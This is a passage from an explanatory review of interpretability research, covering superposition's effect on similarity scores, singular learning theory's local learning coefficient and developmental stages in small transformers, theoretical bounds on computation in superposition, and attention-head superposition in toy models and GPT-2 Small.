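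When two systems store the same n features in independent random directions in m dimensions, their score is about m/(m + n). Two systems that each store the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons score about 0.09. Two systems that share only half of their 1,000 features, but have 300 neurons each, score about 0.12. Simulations by Liu, Issa and colleagues confirmed that systems sharing fewer features can score higher. A small model might therefore match a brain poorly because it compresses its features more, even if it has the right ones.

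Comparing features instead of neurons would avoid this problem. When the researchers trained sparse autoencoders with access to the true features, the similarity scores for the recovered features stayed near 1 until the systems became too narrow for compressed sensing to guarantee recovery. Autoencoders without that access restored part of the similarity. In pretrained vision and language models, autoencoder features also matched better than raw activations. Superposition would predict this, but Shi and colleagues caution that a better match doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found a network's true features.

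Random, unrelated directions are close to a worst case. Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers developed similar interference patterns from different random seeds, probably because some classes look alike, so networks trained on similar data may lose less similarity than the formula suggests. The derivation also assumes that features are uncorrelated, which real features are not, and the results cover only linear measures. Liu, Issa and colleagues tested simulations and AI models rather than brain recordings, so it is still unknown how far superposition lowers the scores between models and brains.

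## What did singular learning theory learn from these small problems?

Sumio Watanabe set out singular learning theory in a 2009 book about statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Neural networks are models of this kind. The theory predicts which solutions Bayesian learning should favour, but nobody can calculate the quantities involved for most networks. The toy model of superposition was small enough for the calculation, and Anthropic had already analysed two-layer transformers with induction heads. Mathematicians at the University of Melbourne and researchers at Timaeus, an organisation that studies how structure develops during training, used both as test cases.

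### What the local learning coefficient counts

The toy model's output depends on the feature directions only through their overlaps, Wᵢ·Wⱼ, so rotating all the directions together changes the weights but not the outputs. If the network ignores a feature, so that the feature's weights are zero, its output is zero whether its bias is −1 or −10.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how much freedom of this kind exists around a solution. Take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is higher than the solution's by less than ε. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly as

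V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

With one weight w and an excess loss of w², these settings form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is ½. If the data constrain d weights in this way, λ is d/2. But if the excess loss is (u + v)², it stays the same when u rises and v falls by the same amount. The allowed settings then form a strip whose width shrinks as √ε, so λ is still ½ even though there are two weights. An excess loss of w⁴ gives ¼, because the valley has a flatter bottom. A solution with a lower λ is simpler because its weights need less precision, with each halving of ε taking about λ extra bits.

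In Bayesian statistics, every weight setting starts with a prior probability, and n training examples multiply it by a factor proportional to e^(−nL), where L is the average loss. Around a solution, only settings with an excess loss below about 1/n keep much of their probability, and their volume is about (1/n)^λ. The region's total is therefore roughly e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy:

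F ≈ nL + λ log n + c

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Since nL grows much faster than λ log n, a simple solution with a high loss can be more probable when there is little data, but a more complex solution with a lower loss eventually becomes more probable. Watanabe proved the general formula, which has further small terms that c includes here.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) related the formula to Ray Solomonoff's older theory of prediction, which gives data a higher probability if short programs can produce them. For a class of computable models, Troiani and Murfet proved that a code for the data based on those probabilities has length at most nL + λ log n, plus smaller terms.

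### The pentagon and the hexagon

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) applied the formula to a toy model with six features and two dimensions. They used its sparsest form, in which every input has exactly one active feature, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They derived an exact expression for the loss in this case and proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero and training can stall. A polygon with fewer corners than there are features leaves some features out. With six features, they classified 18 families of critical points, 15 of them variants of the square, but they don't claim the list is complete.

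| | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| Features represented | 5 | 6 |
| Length of each direction | 1.17 | 1.32 |
| Bias of each represented feature | −0.28 | −0.62 |
| Loss, L | 0.06874 | 0.04819 |
| Local learning coefficient, λ | 7 | 8.5 |

Both coefficients equal half the number of directions in parameter space that the data constrain. The network has 12 weights and six biases, or 18 parameters. At the hexagon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so the data constrain 17 directions and λ is 8.5. At the pentagon, the sixth feature's two weights and its bias can also vary within limits, which leaves 14 directions and a λ of 7. Most of the pentagon's loss, 1/18 or about 0.056, comes from ignoring the sixth feature.

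Without the constant c, the hexagon overtakes the pentagon when

(0.06874 − 0.04819) n = (8.5 − 7) log n

which gives n ≈ 445 examples. The constant moves this point considerably. Chen and colleagues used a normal prior, which penalises the hexagon's longer directions and larger biases. The prior adds 6.38 to the hexagon's free energy and 3.62 to the pentagon's. With the difference included, the crossover comes at about 601 examples. At 200 examples, the formula makes the pentagon about 730 times as probable as the hexagon, and at 1,000 it makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon. The prior is only one contribution to c, and Chen and colleagues assumed that it was the main one because the others are poorly understood.

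These figures use the paper's definition of the loss, which is the plain squared error. The paper's probability model multiplies the squared error by ½. Including that factor would move the crossover to about 1,300 examples, so the prediction holds only if the sampling also left it out.

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled weights in proportion to their Bayesian probability. For each value of n, they generated ten datasets and drew 3,000 samples for each. They then sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the feature directions and the number of positive biases. The switch from pentagons to hexagons came between 600 and 700 examples, though the sorting became unreliable below about 400. The free-energy formula is an approximation for large n, so the prediction could easily have failed with only a few hundred examples.

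### Does ordinary training follow the same path?

Chen and colleagues also trained networks by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known critical points, then dropped suddenly. The estimated coefficient jumped upwards with each drop. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from weights sampled at n = 100, and these runs also spent long periods at the known critical points. The solutions with lower loss had higher estimated coefficients.

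The evidence from training runs is weaker than the evidence from sampling. Chen and colleagues started the first set of runs near a square to make transitions easier to see, but fewer than ten of the 30 runs had one. No run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, the transition that sampling had confirmed, although the hexagon is far more probable at 1,000 examples. They suggest that gradient descent may rarely find a path from one to the other. Like the Bayesian theory of the previous-token head, the comparison also matches changes from more data with changes from more training, even though each run used the same 1,000 examples throughout.

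They therefore proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which every transition seen in training has a Bayesian counterpart, though a Bayesian transition need not show up in training. Their calculations supported this for six of the eight kinds of transition they observed. The results were inconclusive for the other two, which would happen at small n, where the formula is least reliable.

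### Stages in a small transformer

Nobody can calculate λ for a transformer by counting, so researchers estimate it. They start from the trained weights w* and repeatedly take a small step that lowers the loss, add random noise, and pull the weights slightly back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at w*)

where β controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses. In a valley with ordinary quadratic sides, each direction that the data pin down contributes about 1/(2nβ) to the average excess loss, so it adds ½ to the estimate. Directions that don't affect the loss add nothing.

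In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this estimate while training a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages wherever the estimate levelled off, and only then looked for changes inside the model.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned to predict from the current token alone |
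| 900–6,500 | It began to use position and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved |
| 17,000–50,000 | They found no significant change |

The induction circuit was already known, but researchers found the stage boundaries with a measurement that doesn't refer to attention heads. The heads that would later form the circuit had begun to compose with each other in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed it. Training runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages. A transformer trained on linear regression also went through five stages, and the usual measures of curvature didn't show those boundaries clearly.

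The estimated coefficient, λ, fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, so the model became simpler while the previous-token heads were forming. The transitions Chen and colleagues described all increase complexity. A lower λ at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that no theory of network development accounts for these stages. They also didn't establish that changes in λ cause changes in the model, and a later version of their paper replaces "drives" in the title with "and".

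Using plateaus to mark the stages of training can also miss a stage. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which two attention heads first copy overlapping parts of the vocabulary and then specialise. The researchers found the overlapping stage by inspecting the circuits, and would have missed it if they had drawn boundaries only at the peaks and troughs of the measured curves.

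### Coefficients for single heads

A coefficient for the whole model can show when something changes but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated λ for one head at a time in the same transformer, holding all other weights fixed. When they grouped the 16 heads by how λ changed over training, the groups matched the heads' types: previous-token, current-token, induction and "multigram" heads, which memorise common token sequences. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction heads, had lower coefficients than heads that memorise many sequences.

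The types of head were mostly known in advance, but two of the results were new. The two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on ordinary text, but on computer code one had a much higher coefficient. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. Consistent with this, when they deleted each head and looked at which predictions worsened most, the examples for this head contained more punctuation and special characters.

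They also found a circuit for multigrams. Heads in both layers at first memorised simple sequences. Later in training, the first-layer heads' coefficients for these sequences fell, which suggested that the heads had started to support the second layer. To test this, the researchers removed the first-layer heads' contribution only to a second-layer head that matches brackets. This began to worsen that head's predictions for nested brackets at about the point in training when the coefficients had suggested a change. The result is better evidence for the method than rediscovering induction heads, because nobody knew the answer beforehand.

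### Susceptibilities

In physics, a susceptibility measures how a material responds to a small outside influence, such as a magnetic field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, used a small change in the training data as the influence and the loss associated with one attention head as the response. For a token in a given context, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

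Here φ is the rise in total loss as the sampler varies that head's weights, ℓ is the loss on the token, and L is the average loss. If changes to the head that raise the total loss also make this token less likely, χ is negative and the head probably helps predict the token. If those changes make the token more likely, χ is positive and the head probably suppresses it.

Baker and colleagues calculated χ for every head on many thousands of tokens and looked for the main patterns in the table. The strongest pattern reflected where words begin and end, and accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next strongest accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. It did the same in four models trained from different seeds. The method recovers the circuit without testing for induction, although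 the researchers recognised it because they knew from earlier work which heads to expect.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) maps the same data, placing tokens close together if the heads respond to them similarly. During training, repeated sequences separated from other text while the induction circuit formed. Spaces, newlines and tabs also moved away from the rest, forming what the researchers call a "spacing fin". They link it to a previously unknown mechanism for counting spaces. Spacing matters so much partly because the tokeniser splits many sentences so that spaces become separate tokens. The maps were similar across four seeds.

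Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used susceptibilities to choose training data. If χ predicts how a change in the data affects a model's structure, then inverting the table of susceptibilities gives the change in data needed for a chosen effect. Giving more weight to the tokens most associated with the induction circuit made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. Even without Bayesian theory, one would expect repeated text to have this effect, and the retraining experiments with influence functions had a similar result.

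Their other experiment tests the theory more directly. A transformer had to judge sequences of brackets, and two rules fitted the training data perfectly, one requiring the brackets to nest correctly and the other requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. When the losses are equal, the free-energy formula favours the rule with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet calculated which training examples would raise λ for one rule relative to the other and gave them more weight, which changed the proportion of trained models that learned each rule. The most useful examples were sequences that nearly satisfied one of the rules. Someone might also have chosen these by hand, so the result doesn't prove that training responds to λ itself.

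### The case against the method, and larger models

The main theoretical objection is that gradient descent doesn't sample from a Bayesian distribution. Wang and Murfet concede that the correspondence between the two is an unproven hypothesis, and offer their experiments as evidence for it. Those experiments involve ordinary training and show that the predictions worked in small models, but not why. The missing transition from pentagon to hexagon shows that gradient descent and Bayesian sampling can differ even in a network with 18 parameters.

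λ is also hard to estimate in practice. The formula for λ̂ assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. In the toy model, where λ can't be negative, Chen and colleagues got negative estimates for some solutions unless they adjusted the sampler. For transformers, the true value of λ isn't known, so Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates for different heads but not the numbers themselves. Baker and colleagues say their main limitation is the quality of the sampling.

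The complaint that the test cases had known answers applies to the induction circuit but not to the multigram circuit or the spacing fin. Researchers also need some known answers to calibrate a new method. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports 510 interpretable groups of tokens in Pythia-14M, about half of which match features from a sparse autoencoder. The matches support those groups, but the others could be discoveries or mistakes. The groups stayed coherent when the researchers measured them with susceptibilities from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

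Others have applied the coefficient and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers. But *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) points out that nobody had compared the estimates at this scale with a mechanism established by other means. The three UCLA researchers made this comparison in Pythia-1B, on the task of closing nested brackets. They first used interventions to identify 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP layers as the circuit for this task, then measured the geometry.

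They found that the standard sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back hard enough to prevent this left an estimate that reflected only the prior. When they kept the samples inside a region where predictions barely changed, ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate, and the correction for anything else was about 0.03% in a typical case. Singular learning theory can handle valleys in the loss that aren't quadratic, which is partly what distinguishes it from older methods, but that ability made almost no difference here.

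The comparison with the circuit gave mixed results. At the end of training, ranking all 144 components by estimated coefficient gave a fairly similar order to ranking them by how much deleting each one changed the predictions, with a correlation of 0.64. During training, changes in a component's total curvature also tracked changes in its effect, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced the component's own effect with the median for the whole model, so most of the agreement reflected a trend that the components shared. On brackets in natural text, where they hadn't identified the circuit, the correlation between the two rankings at the end of training was only 0.16.

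## How much can a network compute with features in superposition?

The theory so far is mostly about storing features and reading them back. A useful network must also compute new features from old ones, such as "a legal text in French" from "in French" and "about law". Anthropic's only example of this was its absolute-value network, and Anthropic left open what other computations are possible.

A layer can store exponentially many features in nearly perpendicular directions, but computing a new feature takes a nonlinear step, and a layer has only one such step per neuron. *Compressed Computation* (2025) distinguishes two resulting difficulties. A layer's input features may already be in superposition, and the layer may have fewer neurons than functions to compute. Anthropic's network faced only the second difficulty, because each of its inputs arrived on a separate coordinate.

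### The AND of every pair

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a task with m features that are either on (1) or off (0), with at most s on at once. For every pair of features, a layer of neurons must make it possible to read off whether both are on. One neuron can do this for one pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. But with 1,000 features, using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons.

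In the cheaper solution, each neuron watches a random subset of the features and outputs

ReLU(number of watched features that are on − 1)

Each neuron therefore responds whenever any two or more of its input features are on. Averaging all the neurons that take both A and B as inputs gives the value of "A and B".

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, a fiftieth of the naive number, and each watches any given feature with probability 5%. A neuron then watches about 50 features, which form 1,225 pairs, and about 25 neurons watch both A and B. With four features on, the average readings are:

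| Features that are on | Reading for "A and B" |
|---|---|
| A, B and two others | 1.10 |
| A and three others | 0.15 |
| Four others | 0.01 |

Other active features make some of these neurons respond wrongly, but few of the 25 neurons receive input from the same other features, so averaging reduces the errors. The readings still vary from case to case, by about 0.08 in the second row, and more neurons would reduce this variation.

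Hänni and colleagues proved that the number of neurons needed for an error below ε grows only as log⁸m/ε², far slower than m². But the bound is useless at ordinary sizes. For 1,000 features, log⁸m is about 5 million with natural logarithms, ten times the naive number of neurons. Shi and colleagues make the same point for a million features, where log⁸m is about 25 billion with base-two logarithms. The proof uses many more neurons than the example because it has to cover every pair and every allowed input.

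### Why the paper gives two exponents

When the input features are packed into d dimensions, the paper's abstract gives the required width as m^(2/3) neurons, while the theorem gives √m, both ignoring logarithms. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but readers can check the exponents by adding up the noise.

A neuron can no longer watch a feature directly. It has to use an estimate of the feature, which is off by about 1/√d because the directions overlap. In this construction each neuron watches about m/√d features, again ignoring logarithms. The errors have random signs, so their total is about

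√(m/√d) · 1/√d = √m / d^(3/4)

The signal has size 1, so the noise stays below it only if d is larger than m^(2/3). For a million features, that means more than 10,000 neurons. With √m neurons, or 1,000, the noise would be 5.6 times the signal. The random-subset construction therefore supports the abstract's exponent. The appendix derives the theorem from a more general result in which m counts pairs instead of features, so the √m may be a notation error.

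A different network might still need no more than √m neurons. Hänni and colleagues also studied a layer with random Gaussian weights, in which every neuron reads from the whole packed input. To compute "A and B", the readout adds the activations of neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign and subtracts the rest. When both features are on, the neurons with matching signs respond more strongly on average, and when only one is on, the two groups cancel. The readout uses each neuron's actual weights, overlaps included, so features that are off contribute no noise. By this argument, the number of packed features can grow as any fixed power of d. The proof requires activations to have nearly constant length, as they do if the same number of features is on for every input. Otherwise, the network needs two more layers to even out the lengths.

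This result also makes probe results harder to interpret. If an untrained layer already makes every AND readable, then finding "French and legal" in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could also explain Sam Marks's puzzling finding that probes could read the XOR of arbitrary pairs of concepts ("one or the other but not both") from language models. XOR equals a + b − 2(a AND b), so if a probe can read a, b and their AND, it can also read their XOR.

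### Readable features and error correction

Researchers often call a feature linearly represented if a flat boundary separates the activations where it is on from those where it is off. Hänni and colleagues require more. There must be a direction r_k such that, for every input x,

|r_k · a(x) − f_k(x)| < ε

where a(x) is the activation and f_k(x) is 1 or 0. Every reading must therefore be close to the right value. Anthropic's toy model has a looser standard, which applies a ReLU to the reading and asks only for a small average error.

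To justify the stricter definition, Hänni and colleagues argue that two features can each have a separating boundary while no MLP layer can produce one for their AND. Their example doesn't show this. The features are "x₁ is positive" and "x₂ is positive", and three neurons are enough to compute

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

which equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂ and so is positive exactly when both are. A better reason for the definition is that separation alone leaves no margin for error. If x₁ is 0.001, the slightest interference can turn a yes into a no, and features in superposition always interfere.

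Small errors also grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate AND layers with error-correction layers. A correction layer reads each feature and writes it, as a pattern of +1s and −1s, into a random set of about √(d/s) neurons. It then rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. ReLUs can do this rounding. The step from 0 to 1, for example, is

3 [ReLU(x − ⅓) − ReLU(x − ⅔)]

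which is 0 up to ⅓ and 1 from ⅔ onwards, so any error smaller than a third disappears. New errors arise where active features share neurons, but they don't depend on how noisy the input was.

With these layers, a network about m^(2/3)s² neurons wide and 2L layers deep can imitate a circuit of L layers with m logic gates each. This holds if at most s gates are on in any layer, and the network may still fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. The exponent ⅔ comes from the same sum of noise, which must stay small at each neuron for the rounding to work. Shi and colleagues note that the published proof is a sketch with draft supporting material.

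### Upper and lower bounds

These constructions show what is possible, but not how much a better one could improve on them. Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* proved the first lower bounds, for a broad class of tasks that includes pairwise logic and permutations.

The argument counts settings of the weights. Suppose a network design must be able to deliver m′ chosen ANDs in any order someone specifies. There are m′! possible orders, and each requires different weights, so the weights must hold at least

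log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ log₂ m′

bits. A network of width d with a fixed number of layers has on the order of d² weights. If each holds a fixed number of bits, d must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′). For 499,500 outputs this is about 3,000 neurons, ignoring constants.

Adler and Shavit also gave a construction with about √m′ log m′ neurons for inputs with at most two active features. The two bounds differ only by a factor of √(log m′), which is about 4 in this example. For features that affect few outputs, their network uses a different set of neurons for each output, though these sets overlap. Features that affect many outputs share a code for the inputs. The network recovers each answer exactly, so layers can be stacked without accumulating errors.

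The lower bound is consistent with the result of Hänni and colleagues, who needed only log⁸m/ε² neurons for all pairs of unpacked features. "All pairs" is one fixed function, so the weights don't have to record which of many functions to compute. The 499,500 readouts, each a separate list of d numbers, also lie outside their network. A later layer that used all of these results would have to store that information in its own weights.

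In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) reached a similar limit for small circuits spread over several layers. The number of these circuits a network can run grows roughly as the square of its width, while the number of features it can store grows exponentially. They also correct the error calculations in Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition*, under which errors would have grown too fast from layer to layer.

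Adler and colleagues then looked for these mechanisms in trained networks, an approach they called combinatorial interpretability. In 2025 they trained two-layer networks on formulas made of pairwise ANDs. The signs of the learned weights were enough to identify neurons that served as channels for particular outputs, as in the construction for features that affect few outputs. This is evidence that training can produce at least part of such a solution, though only on the kind of task the theory covers.

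### The dispute over 50 neurons

Researchers argued for longer about a simpler trained network. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features. A network that used one neuron per feature could compute 50 of them exactly but would have to ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than such a network would, and Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

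Jai Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to a detail of the set-up. The network received its inputs as random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Because the directions overlapped slightly, the task was equivalent to training a plain network on the target

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M holds the overlaps. The network could therefore lower its loss by fitting the linear term Mx, without computing any additional ReLUs. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared, even in a network first trained with the mixing. The advantage was greatest when the mixing had a scale of about 0.03, close to the typical overlap of random directions in 1,000 dimensions (1/√1000). The trained weights also lay mostly along the 50 strongest directions of M. The curves come from single runs and the full mechanism remains unexplained,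 but the test with M at zero is hard to reconcile with the original interpretation.

Stefan Heimersheim, an author of both papers, then helped find a version of the network in which features do share neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square, with an average of two of the 100 features active at a time. The network still computed only half the features when trained on squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained on fourth powers. Its loss was then 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half the features.

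A short calculation shows why the loss matters so much. Suppose one feature is active with strength 1. If 50 neurons serve 100 features and every output has full strength, the Welch bound implies that the squared leaks into the other 99 outputs add up to at least 1 on average. If the network scales all its outputs down to a fraction g, its squared error is at least

(1 − g)² + g²

which is never below ½. A network that ignores half the features also averages ½, and it has no interference when two features are active, so squared error gives no reason to share. With fourth powers, and the leaks spread evenly, the error becomes

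(1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99

This falls to about 0.006 at g = 0.82, while the network that ignores half the features still averages ½. The trained network did scale its outputs down, by an average factor of about 0.81. Its advantage is smaller than calculated, probably because its leaks are less even and more than one feature is often active. Anthropic's absolute-value network could share neurons under squared error because it applied a second ReLU to its outputs, which removes negative leaks.

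Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does it. Each feature has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that respond to it, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The weights from a feature to its own neurons are about 0.34, and its weights to other neurons are about −0.02. The output weights nearly invert the input weights. When the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto a second feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

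They then rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it, and the scale of the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. A code they designed themselves, with five neurons per feature and little overlap, did about as well, with a ratio of 1.12. The remaining difference from the trained network comes from variation in the individual weights, which they can't yet explain. Rebuilding the network is much stronger evidence than the low loss that misled the researchers in the first study, because it tests the proposed mechanism directly.

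The learned code resembles Hänni and colleagues' random subsets, though the task uses continuous values instead of ANDs. Gibson (2026) independently found binary codes in a network that only has to report which inputs are active, regardless of their strength. That task is closer to the theory's on-or-off setting. Gibson's analysis left nearly the same details unexplained.

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) provide separate evidence that the loss determines the outcome. They trained 400 small networks and calculated the least leakage any linear readout of each could achieve. Networks trained on a fourth-power loss came within 0.02% of the theoretical minimum, while those trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum. But random directions also come very close to the minimum, so coming close doesn't show that a network has learned a clever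 arrangement. The trained codes guaranteed recovery with more features active at once than random ones did, but this advantage shrank from 42% to 18% as the networks became wider.

Language models are trained to minimise a different loss, cross-entropy, which penalises giving the correct next token a low probability. None of these experiments shows which kind of solution cross-entropy favours.

### Signs of error correction in language models

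If language models compute in superposition over many layers, they should have some way to remove noise. Small changes to an activation should then fade, while larger ones should alter the output abruptly. In 2024 Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found plateaus in GPT-2 small, where small changes to the activations barely affected the output. Hänni and colleagues call this "weak evidence" of error correction. The model could tolerate small changes for other reasons, and the experiment did not identify neurons that remove noise.

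How often neurons fire is also unclear evidence. In the construction by Linsefors and Bushnaq, neurons that serve no active circuit stay off, which keeps noise from spreading. About 20% of GPT-2's MLP neurons are active at a time, far more than their construction would lead us to expect. They reply that two ReLUs can block noise together while both are active, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat above 1 as well as below 0. That may be right, but then frequent firing can't count against the theory.

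They do predict, more specifically, that each circuit will use only a small share of a layer's neurons, because every connection that carries a signal also carries noise. In preliminary experiments, Linsefors saw such sparse connections in one-layer toy networks only after adding noise to the inputs. The 50-neuron network had a single layer and received clean inputs, so it had no earlier errors to correct. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list as an open question whether deeper trained networks develop correction layers.

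## Does superposition also occur across attention heads and layers?

Anthropic's 2022 toy model has one bottleneck and no attention. A transformer has several attention heads in every layer and often dozens of layers, so its computations could also overlap across heads and layers. Several heads could together move one kind of information, and several layers could together build one feature. Studying one head or one layer at a time would then be misleading.

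### What heads could share

In the toy model, features compete for dimensions. Attention heads also have a limited amount of attention to distribute. A head in GPT-2 Small moves 64 numbers at a time, enough for several unrelated facts, but its attention weights at any position add up to one, so it can't attend fully to two places at once.

Here, an attention unit means a rule for where to look, together with the information to fetch from there. Attention superposition would mean that a layer has more units than heads, with some units spread over several heads and some heads implementing several units. The resulting errors would differ from interference between features, because a head could fetch the information specified by one unit from the place specified by another.

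Finding that a head has several functions isn't enough to show superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron can respond to several features even when the features' directions are at right angles, and a head could likewise perform unrelated functions in separate dimensions.

### Toy models of attention superposition

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. They chose skip-trigrams that start with the same token but end differently, such as 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5. A head that attends from 1 or 2 back to 0 copies the same information in both cases, so it can't predict 4 after 1 and 5 after 2. When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models encoded each one in at least two heads, which the researchers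 took to be superposition.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how a simpler model with two heads solves the task:

| Sequence | First head | Second head | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | attends to 1, raises 4 | attends to 0, adds nothing | predicts 4 |
| 1, with no 0 before it | attends to 1, raises 4 | attends to 1, lowers 4 | no prediction |

The same two heads can handle many patterns without error, so the task doesn't create the shortage of heads that the first note assumed. The researchers were no longer sure that "attention head superposition" was the right description.

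Greenspan and Wynroe replied in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*. Anthropic had already corrected its account of the algorithm, so their reply mainly changed the task. In Anthropic's task, the right output depends on which token the head attends *from*. Greenspan and Wynroe kept that token fixed and made the output depend on two earlier tokens. Each sequence ended in 0 and contained two tokens between 1 and 4, possibly the same one twice, and each of the ten pairs had its own arbitrary answer.

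A model with two heads solved this perfectly. Each head attended to only one token, chosen by a strict order of preference, and one head's order was the reverse of the other's. In one example, the first head preferred 2, then 3, 4 and 1, while the second preferred 1, then 4, 3 and 2. If the sequence contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3, which rules out 2 because the head would have attended to that first. The remaining pairs are 3-3, 3-4 and 3-1, and the head raises the answers to all three. The second head attends to 4, which rules out 1, and raises the answers to 4-4, 4-3 and 4-2. The answer to 3-4 is the only one that both heads raise.

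This is a clearer case of heads sharing a computation, but the task doesn't force them to share, since Greenspan and Wynroe found that one head with at least four dimensions can solve it alone. They also didn't vary how often the tokens appeared, so they couldn't say whether sparsity encourages sharing, as it does in the 2022 model. They had hoped to study heads in a language model, but found the task they chose too complicated.

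Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) credited their work and described a third toy model, with five attention units and two heads. Unit i has a random, sparse attention pattern Aᵢ and a random, sparse matrix Oᵢ for the information it moves. The model receives these ready-made and learns only how strongly to place each unit in each head. If mᵢ lists the two strengths for unit i, the heads together compute

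Σᵢ Σⱼ (mᵢ·mⱼ) Aᵢ x Oⱼ

followed by a ReLU. The terms with i = j are the ones the model needs. In the others, information meant for unit j comes from the places where unit i looks. The overlaps mᵢ·mⱼ play the same part as Wᵢ·Wⱼ in the original toy model, and the five units settled into a similar geometry. That resemblance follows largely from the set-up. A real head also has to compute its attention pattern from queries and keys, and can't simply add up five existing ones. The experiment shows what attention superposition could look like, but not that training produces it in a normal transformer.

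Other outsiders went straight to a remedy. *Gated Attention Blocks* reports preliminary progress towards an attention layer without this kind of superposition.

### Heads with several purposes in GPT-2

Evidence from language models came first from independent researchers working with Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained these autoencoders on the combined output of all the heads in a layer. Each direction dᵢ in the learned dictionary then consists of one slice per head, and the length of a slice shows how much that head contributes:

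share of head k = ‖dᵢ,ₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢ,ⱼ‖

They examined the ten features most strongly associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. For only 14 heads were all ten closely related, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads have more than one role. They checked one case without the autoencoder. Deleting head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) hurt performance on two unrelated tasks, copying digits and completing web links, more than deleting any other head in that layer did.

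Kissane and colleagues also found hundreds of induction features, each for a single token. One is active when the current token came just before "board" earlier in the text, which makes "board" likely to come next. In a million tokens, the feature was inactive in 68 cases that fitted this pattern. The researchers checked all 68 by hand and found that "board" was not a sensible prediction, often because the text contained a stronger match for another token.

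The features also suggested why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5. Head 5.5 works when one token matches, while head 5.1 mostly needs at least two matching tokens in a row. On random sequences, head 5.1's attention to the right token rose from less than 0.3 with one matching token to more than 0.7 with longer matches, while head 5.5's was already 0.7 with one. When Kissane and colleagues changed the earlier of the matching tokens in ordinary text with longer matches, head 5.1's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43. Some induction heads that seem redundant may therefore have different roles, though this is one pair in one small model.

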